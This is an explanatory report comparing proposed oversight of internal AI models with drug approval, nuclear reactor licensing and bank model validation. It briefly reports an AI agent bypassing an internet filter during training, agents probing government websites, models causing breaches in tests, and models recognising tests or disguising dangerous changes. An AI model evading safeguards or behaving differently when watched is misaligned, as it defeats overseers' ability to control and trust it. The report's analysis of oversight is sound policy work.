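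The lack of agreed endpoints for AI safety is a serious obstacle to applying the last stage of drug approval to AI, because at that stage a company has to show that a drug works and that its benefits justify its risks. The first stage is easier, since the company only has to show that a small trial would be reasonably safe. An AI developer might be able to show the equivalent with evidence about its network barriers and its ability to shut the model down, even if nobody could measure the model's overall safety.

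The danger that harm will spread is a reason for stricter rules than medicine has. The problem of having many organisations involved is smaller in-house, because one company usually trains, holds and uses the model.

The remaining objection is delay. Full drug approval takes years of trials, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. The IND's wait is only 30 days, but even that would set back a developer whose rivals might not have to wait, especially rivals in countries without such a rule. It could also hold up research on the model's own faults. A shorter wait before isolated use and a longer one before internet access would reduce these problems. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks without any law requiring it to, which suggests that a large developer can survive delays of about this length.

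### Pauses without a regulator

That pause followed the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.

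In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models, too, had caused breaches during tests.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional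 safeguards.

| | Clinical hold | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | An FDA official | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Evidence | Signs of danger, or too little information | The Hugging Face breach | Apparently, breaches during its tests | An agent that bypassed a filter, or agents that probed government sites |
| What stopped | Giving the drug to people | Some reinforcement learning | Some cybersecurity tests and training | Most work with tools on its strongest models |
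| Who could lift it | The FDA | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The companies acted on broader grounds than a regulator might have had, and probably faster. They had the logs, while the FDA relies heavily on what a drug company tells it. A drug company must report within seven days any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that its drug may have caused, and clinical holds would be much less effective without that duty. An AI regulator that could order a pause but had no similar right to information might have learned about the Hugging Face breach from the news.

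A company's pause is weakest when the company decides whether to restart. OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it lifted the August hold on its largest training run. The incident may not have involved that run, but outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier problem before restarting. Under a clinical hold, the regulator decides when work can restart, and it doesn't lose money while the work is stopped.

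Competition can also make a company less willing to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did pause some work six months later, though its policy did not require it to.

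An AI regulator would need a broader hold than the clinical hold, which lets a drug company keep making the drug and studying it in the laboratory. That is reasonable for a drug, which harms only people who take it. A hold that stopped employees from using an AI model but let its training continue would not have prevented the incident of 20 September, which happened during a training run.

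## Approving operation and controlling changes: nuclear reactors

A nuclear power plant can run for decades after its regulator approves it, and the operator keeps changing it. Engineers replace pumps, rewrite procedures and load fresh fuel every 18 months or two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can't review every new valve, but it can't let operators redesign their safety systems on their own either. Its rule for deciding which changes need its approval is probably the most useful part of nuclear law for AI, since Kwon and Casper found that AI developers largely decide for themselves which changes to an internal model matter.

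### What an operator must show before starting

eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* contains the main American licensing rules. Traditionally, a company needs one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, though it can now apply for both together. To get the operating licence, it must submit a final safety analysis report. This document describes the plant and works through possible accidents, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, to show that the safety systems would cope.

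The licence also includes technical specifications, which the operator can't change without the NRC's approval. They include:

- safety limits, such as a maximum pressure. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.
- limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment that must be working. If one of two emergency generators fails, for example, the operator often has three days to repair it before it must shut the reactor down.
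- surveillance requirements, which set how often staff must test the equipment.

Other licence conditions concern the staff. Only people with an operator's licence may handle the controls, and one of them must be at them whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, staff may depart from the licence if this is necessary to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

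The limiting conditions would be fairly easy to copy. A developer and its regulator could agree that if the system that monitors a model fails, the model's agents may run for ten more minutes and must then stop. Otherwise, engineers would have to make that decision during the failure, when stopping the agents might mean losing a day's work.

The accident analysis would be much harder for an AI developer than for nuclear engineers, who can calculate what happens inside a reactor when a pipe breaks. The developer could list some accidents, such as theft of a model's weights or a model's escape from a test environment, but couldn't calculate how most of them would unfold.

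### Research reactors

Research reactors are the closest nuclear parallel to in-house AI experiments. About 30 operate in the United States, mostly at universities. The smallest produce a few watts of heat and the largest 20 megawatts, while a big power reactor produces more than 3,000 megawatts. Congress told the regulator to regulate research reactors only as much as needed to protect the public and national security, while still allowing "widespread and diverse" research.

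These reactors still need a licence, a safety analysis and technical specifications, but they have simpler emergency plans than power plants and no resident inspectors. A committee at the facility reviews each new type of experiment, and researchers can then repeat it without another full review. The technical specifications limit what an experiment may contain or do. Many, for example, forbid putting more than 25 milligrams of explosive in the reactor.

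An AI developer's test programme could work in much the same way, with a committee approving types of test within limits that a regulator sets. However, research reactors get lighter treatment because they are small and hold far less radioactive material than a power plant. Stix and colleagues similarly gave test reactors less attention because their accidents usually stay local. Internal AI models are often more capable than the ones on sale, so a developer can't claim lighter treatment on the same grounds.

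A regulator can keep even a research reactor shut down for years. On 3 February 2021, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland restarted their 20-megawatt reactor after refuelling it. They had not properly latched one fuel element, which came loose, overheated and partly melted. Radiation doses to the public stayed far below the legal limits. But the fuel had exceeded a safety limit, so the institute needed the NRC's permission to restart, which took more than two years to get.

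OpenAI's September 2026 pause lasted only 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A two-year investigation would last longer than the useful life of most AI models, so a regulator would have to investigate much faster than the NRC did.

### The British safety case

American rules specify in some detail what an operator must analyse. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation mostly sets goals, and the operator must argue in a safety case that its plant meets them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

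They trace the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that this approach didn't encourage companies to consider the safety of the whole system. A company could follow every rule and still miss a danger that the people who wrote the rules hadn't thought of.

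British operators must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which in practice means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. They must also grade proposed changes by their importance to safety, and the regulator can require operators to get its agreement before making the most important ones.

Companies that design reactors for Britain also write safety reports. GE-Hitachi's *Deterministic Safety Analysis*, one chapter of the report on its BWRX-300 design, covers the most severe faults expected while the reactor is running and one fuel-handling accident. It states at the start that it leaves out accidents that damage the core and faults in the fuel pool. A safety case for an AI model should also state at the start what it leaves out, because a reader could otherwise mistake a convincing argument about hacking for an argument about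 every danger.

The two countries differ less than this suggests, since American operators also write their own safety analysis and British inspectors judge operators' analyses against published principles. For AI, the British approach has the advantage that a government can use it before anyone knows which detailed rules to write. But it needs inspectors who can find the flaw in an expert's argument, and few governments employ many people who could do this for a frontier model.

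### Changes an operator may make alone

The American rule on changes is section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, and eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives its current text. NRC guidance sets out three steps: deciding whether the rule applies, screening the change and evaluating it.

The operator first checks whether a more specific rule covers the change and whether the change would alter the technical specifications. If it would, the operator needs a licence amendment, however minor the change.

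At the screening step, engineers ask whether the change affects a "design function", meaning something the safety analysis relies on the plant to do. They also ask whether it affects how the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the function works. If it affects none of these, the operator can go ahead. Repainting the canteen would clearly pass, but replacing an old control panel with software probably wouldn't, because one programming error could disable several pieces of equipment at once.

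A change that affects a design function needs an evaluation. The operator must get a licence amendment first if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
2. make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
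5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility that safety equipment will malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the operator used to show the plant was safe.

The last question stops an operator from eliminating a problem on paper by switching to a more favourable calculation. Without an amendment, the operator may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose, and may adjust an existing method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious.

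If the answer to all eight questions is no, the operator can make the change without asking the NRC. The operator must still write down its reasons and send the NRC a brief summary of such changes at least every 24 months. An AI model may be obsolete within 24 months, so an AI regulator would need the summaries weekly or monthly.

The word "minimal" dates from a revision of the rule published in the Federal Register (1999). Under the old wording, an operator needed approval if a change might increase the risk at all. The staff proposed that an increase in the consequences of an accident would be minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to any stricter guideline. For example, if the calculated radiation dose was 15 units and the limit was 25, an increase to 16 would count as minimal.

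The NRC's staff and the industry agreed on the 10%, but the agency's advisers objected that nobody had properly justified it. The advisers also wanted a clearer account of how to manage a series of small changes. Their concern was reasonable, because seven changes that each use a tenth of the remaining gap together use more than half of the original gap. An AI developer that gave a model slightly more access every week could similarly pass every check and still end up with a far more dangerous system.

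### San Onofre

The best-known failure of this rule was probably at the San Onofre plant in California. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators, in which thousands of thin tubes carry hot radioactive water. Each new generator had 377 more tubes than the old one and lacked the old one's central support. Edison got NRC approval for changes to the technical specifications, but decided under section 50.59 that the new design did not require a license amendment.

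In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use. Inspections found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the plant's two reactors. The manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated how fast steam would flow around the tubes. Little radiation escaped, but Edison closed both reactors permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to question Edison's evaluation.

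A full review might also have missed the error, since the NRC would have started from the same calculations by the manufacturer. But it would have given experts outside the company a reason to look at the design before anyone installed it. An AI developer that evaluates its own changes has the same weakness if its tests are poor, and no outside experts currently have the job of checking.

### Core damage frequency

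When an operator applies to change its licence, the NRC may consider the core damage frequency as well as the operator's argument. This is the estimated rate of serious damage to the reactor's fuel, usually given per year of operation. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply that rate by the chance that the safety systems then fail.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years. If its emergency generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such cases, and staff can't restore power in time in one of every ten of those failures, this sequence damages the core about 3.3 times in a million years:

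1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 ≈ 3.3 in a million per year

Adding up all the sequences gives the plant's total. The NRC then compares the total and the proposed increase with the bands in its Regulatory Guide 1.174.

| Increase in core damage frequency per year | How the NRC normally treats the application |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without needing a calculated total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
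| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider it |

Suppose a plant's total is 30 in a million a year. A change that adds 0.5 in a million falls in the lowest band, so the NRC would consider it with few questions about the total. A change that adds 4 in a million falls in the middle band. The NRC would consider it because the new total of 34 in a million is well below the limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. If the plant had started at 98 in a million, the second change would have taken it over that limit.

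An operator might try to split the second change into eight smaller ones of 5 in 10 million each, so the NRC expects operators to track the cumulative effect. It also has a separate set of bands, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a lot of radiation before people nearby can leave.

These estimates could be badly wrong. Power reactors worldwide have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 years of operation, eight times the rate in the example. The comparison is a bit unfair because it mixes very different designs, but it is a good reason not to rely on the estimates alone.

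The NRC's guide requires an engineering assessment as well as risk calculations, because a calculation can't include failures that nobody has foreseen. It treats core damage frequency as a substitute for the agency's broader public health goals. The applicant must show that the plant would keep several layers of protection and that one cause couldn't easily disable all of them. The applicant must also avoid relying too heavily on staff procedures to make up for weaker equipment.

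### Three changes to an AI model

Suppose a regulator has approved a developer's use of an internal coding model. The model can change the company's product code, but an engineer reviews each change before it takes effect. The developer now wants to replace the model with a new version, let the model change the code used to train other models, or remove the human review. The nuclear questions, adapted to AI, have fairly clear answers in each case.

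| | New model version | Write access to training code | No human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause a new type of accident? | Possibly; testing may show | Yes; the model could tamper with its successors | Probably not, but known ones become more likely |
| Could it weaken a barrier? | Yes, if the new version is better at finding security flaws | Yes, if the model can also reach the monitoring code | Yes; it removes one |
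| Do the earlier safety tests still apply? | Only partly | Not if they assumed the model had no such access | Not if they relied on the reviewer |
| How much more likely is a serious accident? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Under a rule like section 50.59, all three changes would need approval. Approval seems right for the training code and the human review, but a developer may produce a new version every week and couldn't wait for a decision on each.

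Nuclear plants have a similar problem with fuel. Operators replace about a third of it at each refuelling, so the reactor's core is slightly different each time. The NRC approves the methods for calculating a new core's limits. The operator then uses those methods and reports the results, usually without a licence amendment.

An AI regulator could similarly approve a set of tests and let the developer use any new version that passes, as long as its permissions stay the same. Models are harder to test than fuel, though, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has recommended that developers track whether their models do this.

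The last row of the table is much harder to fill in, even for removing human review, which looks like the easiest case because the company can count how often reviewers catch something dangerous. Suppose reviewers have checked 10,000 changes and found none that would have caused a serious accident. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 5,000 agents each making one change a day, or about 1.8 million changes a year, could cause more than 500 serious accidents a year.

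To show with the same confidence that such accidents would happen less than once in ten years, the company would need about 55 million reviewed changes without one. That would take 30 years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. This also assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous change, including any that a model has disguised.

A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of a meltdown without data from thousands of meltdowns, by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have no similar failure rates to combine, and they can't assume that failures are independent. If one model writes code and a copy of it checks that code, both may overlook the same flaw. The engineering half of the NRC's guide would be useful here, because a regulator could ask, without calculating any probability, whether the checker is different enough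 from the model it checks.

According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed capability limits shared across companies and based partly on "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model passed a limit.

This would be a reasonable trigger for a new review, but it measures what a model can do rather than how likely the model is to cause an accident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't include the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

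### Safety cases for AI

Much of the discussion of AI safety cases starts from the paper by Buhl and colleagues, although a few researchers, companies and officials had raised the idea earlier that year. In their account, a safety case has four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer has to start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

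The paper sketches a case that uses an "inability argument", which claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The developer lists the abilities a model would need, then provides test results showing that it lacks them. This argument weakens as models improve. For more capable models, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

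The sketch also contains a simple form of change control. It allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and the tools around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. A developer that exceeds either allowance must write a new case. With an internal model, a developer could use up such an allowance in weeks.

As an illustration, the paper defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The figure resembles a nuclear limit, but no developer could currently show that its model's risk is below it, so developers would have to persuade a reviewer with their argument and evidence, without the number.

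Still, a safety case would improve on the frameworks that American state laws require, because the developer would have to explain why following its framework makes the model safe enough.

OpenAI took up the idea after its incidents in the summer of 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

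*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a new flaw that could undermine the case, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs.

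Those guidelines covered only training, as The Indian Express notes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews for later stages too. A model now needs one review to move from research to internal deployment and another before release. These reviews resemble the licensing step that most AI laws lack, except that OpenAI approves its own models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the September proposal would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he wasn't sure it would be enough.

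### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

Critics argue that a company can write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. Buhl and colleagues cite several researchers who think safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. They also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

The clearest example comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before, and one purpose of that work was to find dangers of this kind.

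Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence. An outside company, QinetiQ, had supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought the basic problem was that everyone involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

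AI developers don't have a 30-year record to make them complacent, but they are under pressure to launch products and keep up with competitors. A developer could also use its model to help write the safety case, which would be unwise if the case is meant to show that the model can be trusted.

OpenAI's procedure would fix some of what went wrong with the Nimrod. Someone has to look for open hazards and write a dissent report, and one worried executive can veto a run that colleagues want to continue. But the dissenter and the executives all work for OpenAI, and most of them probably gain if the next model succeeds. In November OpenAI also brought in four outside assessors to complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will test specific claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developer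 during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published report, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

The Nimrod case is a strong reason to check a company's safety case, but a weaker reason not to require one. Without the document, the Ministry of Defence would still have had an unsafe aircraft that it believed was safe, and Haddon-Cave would have found it harder to establish who had overlooked what. To check a safety case, a regulator would need the raw test results, the right to run its own tests, and staff who are willing to reject a well-written case.

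### Faster nuclear licensing since 2024

The United States is loosening its rules for nuclear reactors just as people are proposing similar rules for AI. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump, in Executive Order 14300, ordered a complete revision of the agency's rules and a decision on any new reactor within 18 months.

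The main result so far is a 553-page proposal that the NRC issued on 1 July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It contains 17 sets of changes, and the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Under the proposal, operators could use core damage frequency and similar estimates to answer the questions in section 50.59, which would let them make more changes without approval. They could also adopt some new methods of analysis on their own if the NRC had approved their programme for validating such methods.

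Separate guidance already allows something similar. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC accepted an industry method as an alternative to the eight questions.

Supporters argue that the old rules waste time on changes that barely affect safety. Nieh said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC pointed to two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia that opened about seven years late. It suggested that some of the design changes it had to approve during construction may not have mattered for safety. It is hard to say how much of the delay these reviews caused, since the project also had serious problems with its contractors.

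Critics think the government is weakening the regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said the ADVANCE Act would push the NRC towards the bare minimum of regulation. In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had no cause. Another executive order lets the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence.

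Concerns about independence seem more serious than the objections to letting operators make more minor changes. Reviewing harmless changes leaves NRC engineers less time for dangerous ones. The provision on new methods is riskier, because the failure at San Onofre came from a faulty computer model. For AI, approving a developer's validation programme would be quicker than approving each new test, but the regulator would have to keep comparing the programme's predictions with how the models behave.

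## Having models checked by people who did not build them: banks

A large bank may run thousands of models to estimate which borrowers will default, what a complicated contract is worth, or how much the bank could lose on its trades tomorrow. It uses these models in its own business rather than selling them, and it builds many of them itself. In that respect they are about the closest parallel to an AI developer's internal model, but they are usually much simpler. A typical bank model is a statistical formula that turns data into a number.

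For most of these models, American regulators publish guidance on how banks should check them. A few models help determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank must have. A regulator must first approve these models, and then compares their predictions with the bank's actual results. An AI regulator that approved a developer's validation programme would need a similar comparison.

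### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7. It covers the risk that a model is wrong and the risk that people use a sound model for a purpose that doesn't suit it.

The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls for banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. The models that matter most to a bank's decisions should get the most rigorous checks, so banks commonly sort their models into tiers. A model that prices every mortgage might be in the top tier, while one that predicts customer numbers at a branch might be in the bottom tier.

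Developers should record each model's purpose, the theory behind it, the data they used and the results of their tests, including tests with extreme inputs. This "developmental evidence" should let someone new to the model understand how it works and where it is unreliable.

The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on three things:

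- **Incentives.** The challengers should be separate from the developers, and their pay should reward critical review.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to find mistakes, and they need to know the business that uses the model.
- **Influence.** They need enough authority and support from senior managers to make others act on what they find.

Independent validation is the main way banks challenge their models. A bank has a model examined, normally before its first use, by people who did not build it, don't use it and have no stake in the result. If they find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or use it only under tight constraints until the faults are fixed. Developers may do some of the validation work, since they know the model best, but an independent person must review that work and do further checks.

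The bank should keep monitoring a model after it goes into use, validate any material change, and review the model at least once a year. It should also track how often staff override the model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. When developers adjust a model, they should test the old and new versions against the same real outcomes.

The guidance also gives a good reason not to rely on complaints from users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A trader whose model makes his positions look safe has little incentive to ask whether the model is right.

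### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to other kinds of AI.

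| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only a complex method of this kind; not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or rule-based software without such theory |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific mention | Out of scope |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
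| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with other controls if it isn't feasible | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, including independence, but adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

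It also has less force. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states slightly more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors can still act if a bank's poor model management leads it to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The 2011 text was not law either, but bank examiners widely used it as a benchmark.

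Banks still need controls on their use of generative AI, but the footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable ones under its own risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the three agencies planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

SR 11-7 no longer applies to banks, and its replacement excludes the AI models at issue. This makes it a weaker political precedent for regulating AI companies, but doesn't show that its methods failed. The 2011 definition of a model also suited these systems poorly because it covered only methods with quantitative output, so an AI model that writes code would mostly have fallen outside it. Because AI changes rapidly, it makes sense to keep detailed tests out of guidance, but that seems a weak reason to leave a model off an inventory.

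### Models that need a regulator's approval

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards that countries write into their own law. Its standards let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses. The bank has an interest in a model that produces a low figure, so the Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to get a supervisor's explicit approval to use its own model.

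Before approving a model, the supervisor must be satisfied that the bank has enough skilled staff, that its risk management is sound and that the model has a record of reasonable accuracy. The supervisor may also require a period of live testing before approval. A unit separate from the one that built the model must validate it at least once a year. The bank needs new approval before any significant change to the model, and must give the supervisor access to its specifications and parameters on request.

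A trading desk without model approval can keep trading, but the bank must calculate the desk's capital requirement under the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. Supervisors can refuse a model more easily because refusal doesn't close the business. AI has no standard formula, but a regulator could set standard restrictions for unapproved models, such as no internet access and human review of all code. It could then relax them for a developer whose own checks it had approved.

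The Basel rules also limit a bank's freedom to choose between its own model and the standard formula. A bank may not leave a desk out of its application just because the formula would give that desk a lower requirement. If it leaves a desk out, it must wait at least a year before using its model for that desk.

### Counting the bad days

Supervisors check an approved model by backtesting, which compares its forecasts with what happened. The model forecasts value at risk, here the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the forecast for Tuesday is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, Tuesday counts as an exception. A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over 250 trading days, about a year.

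The older test, in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, has three zones: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Under the older rules, a bank multiplied its value at risk by three to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rose to 3.4 after five exceptions, in steps to 3.85 after nine, and to 4 after ten. In simplified terms, a bank whose model gave an average value at risk of $100 million would have needed $300 million in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten.

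The chance that a model produces exactly k exceptions in 250 independent days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the true chance of an exception each day and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. For a sound model, p is 0.01. The chance of no exceptions at all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, and adding the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%. The same calculation for models that underestimate risk gives the other rows below.

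| Share of days the model really covers | Average exceptions a year | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | About 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model therefore falls from the green zone into the yellow zone about one year in nine through bad luck. A model that covers only 97% of days instead of 99% stays green about one year in eight. If losses follow the usual bell curve, that model's figure is about a fifth too low.

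The Basel Committee chose three zones because any single pass mark would either reject too many sound models or accept too many flawed ones. In the yellow zone, the higher multiplier normally applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound, so the supervisor doesn't have to prove a fault. In the red zone, the higher multiplier applies almost automatically. The supervisor can also withdraw permission to use a model with severe problems.

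The calculation assumes that each day is independent, which often isn't true in a crisis. A single market crash can produce several exceptions in a fortnight. The rules allow for this in extraordinary cases, if the bank updates its model quickly.

### The newer Basel test

The Basel Committee has since revised these rules. Its text sets a start date of January 2023, but the rules bind a bank only once its country adopts them. They now base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which reflects how bad those days are. The backtest still uses value at risk. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* keeps the same zones but renames yellow as amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, which is still an increase of one-third.

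The larger change requires each trading desk to pass its own tests, because good results elsewhere in a bank can hide one bad desk. A desk must switch to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in one year against the 99% limit, or more than 30 against a 97.5% limit. The 99% test alone would be lenient. The error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply that a desk whose model covered only 95% of days would pass it slightly more than half the time.

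Each desk also has to pass a profit and loss attribution test. A bank often uses a simplified model to measure a desk's risk and a more detailed one to value its positions. The test compares the daily profits and losses the two models produce for the same positions, and the desk loses the right to use the risk model if they differ too much. A missing figure in the backtest counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out a bad day.

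### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its London traders became known to other traders as the London Whale because he took such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the most detailed public account of what followed.

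In January 2012 a rise in the office's value at risk pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, which cut its value at risk from $132 million to $66 million without the office selling any of the risky positions. This put the office back within its limit, and traders kept buying. The face value of the portfolio's contracts, after subtracting those that offset each other, grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

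In its own review, JPMorgan blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for masking more than $6 billion of losses, GlobalCapital reported in *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. Staff ran the model on a chain of Excel spreadsheets and copied data by hand from one to the next. One spreadsheet calculation divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so this error probably halved the volatility the model measured.

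The bank's independent validators noticed that the manual process was prone to mistakes. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never fully did. They had compared the model with real trading results for only part of a two-month period. The review also found some evidence that they had rushed because of pressure from the office.

A proper backtest would probably have caught an error this large. If losses follow a bell curve and a bank halves a correct 99% loss limit, its losses will exceed the new limit on about one day in eight, or about 30 trading days a year. However, a backtest is reliable only if the reported losses are accurate. According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, managers also pressed traders to understate their losses by about $660 million over several months.

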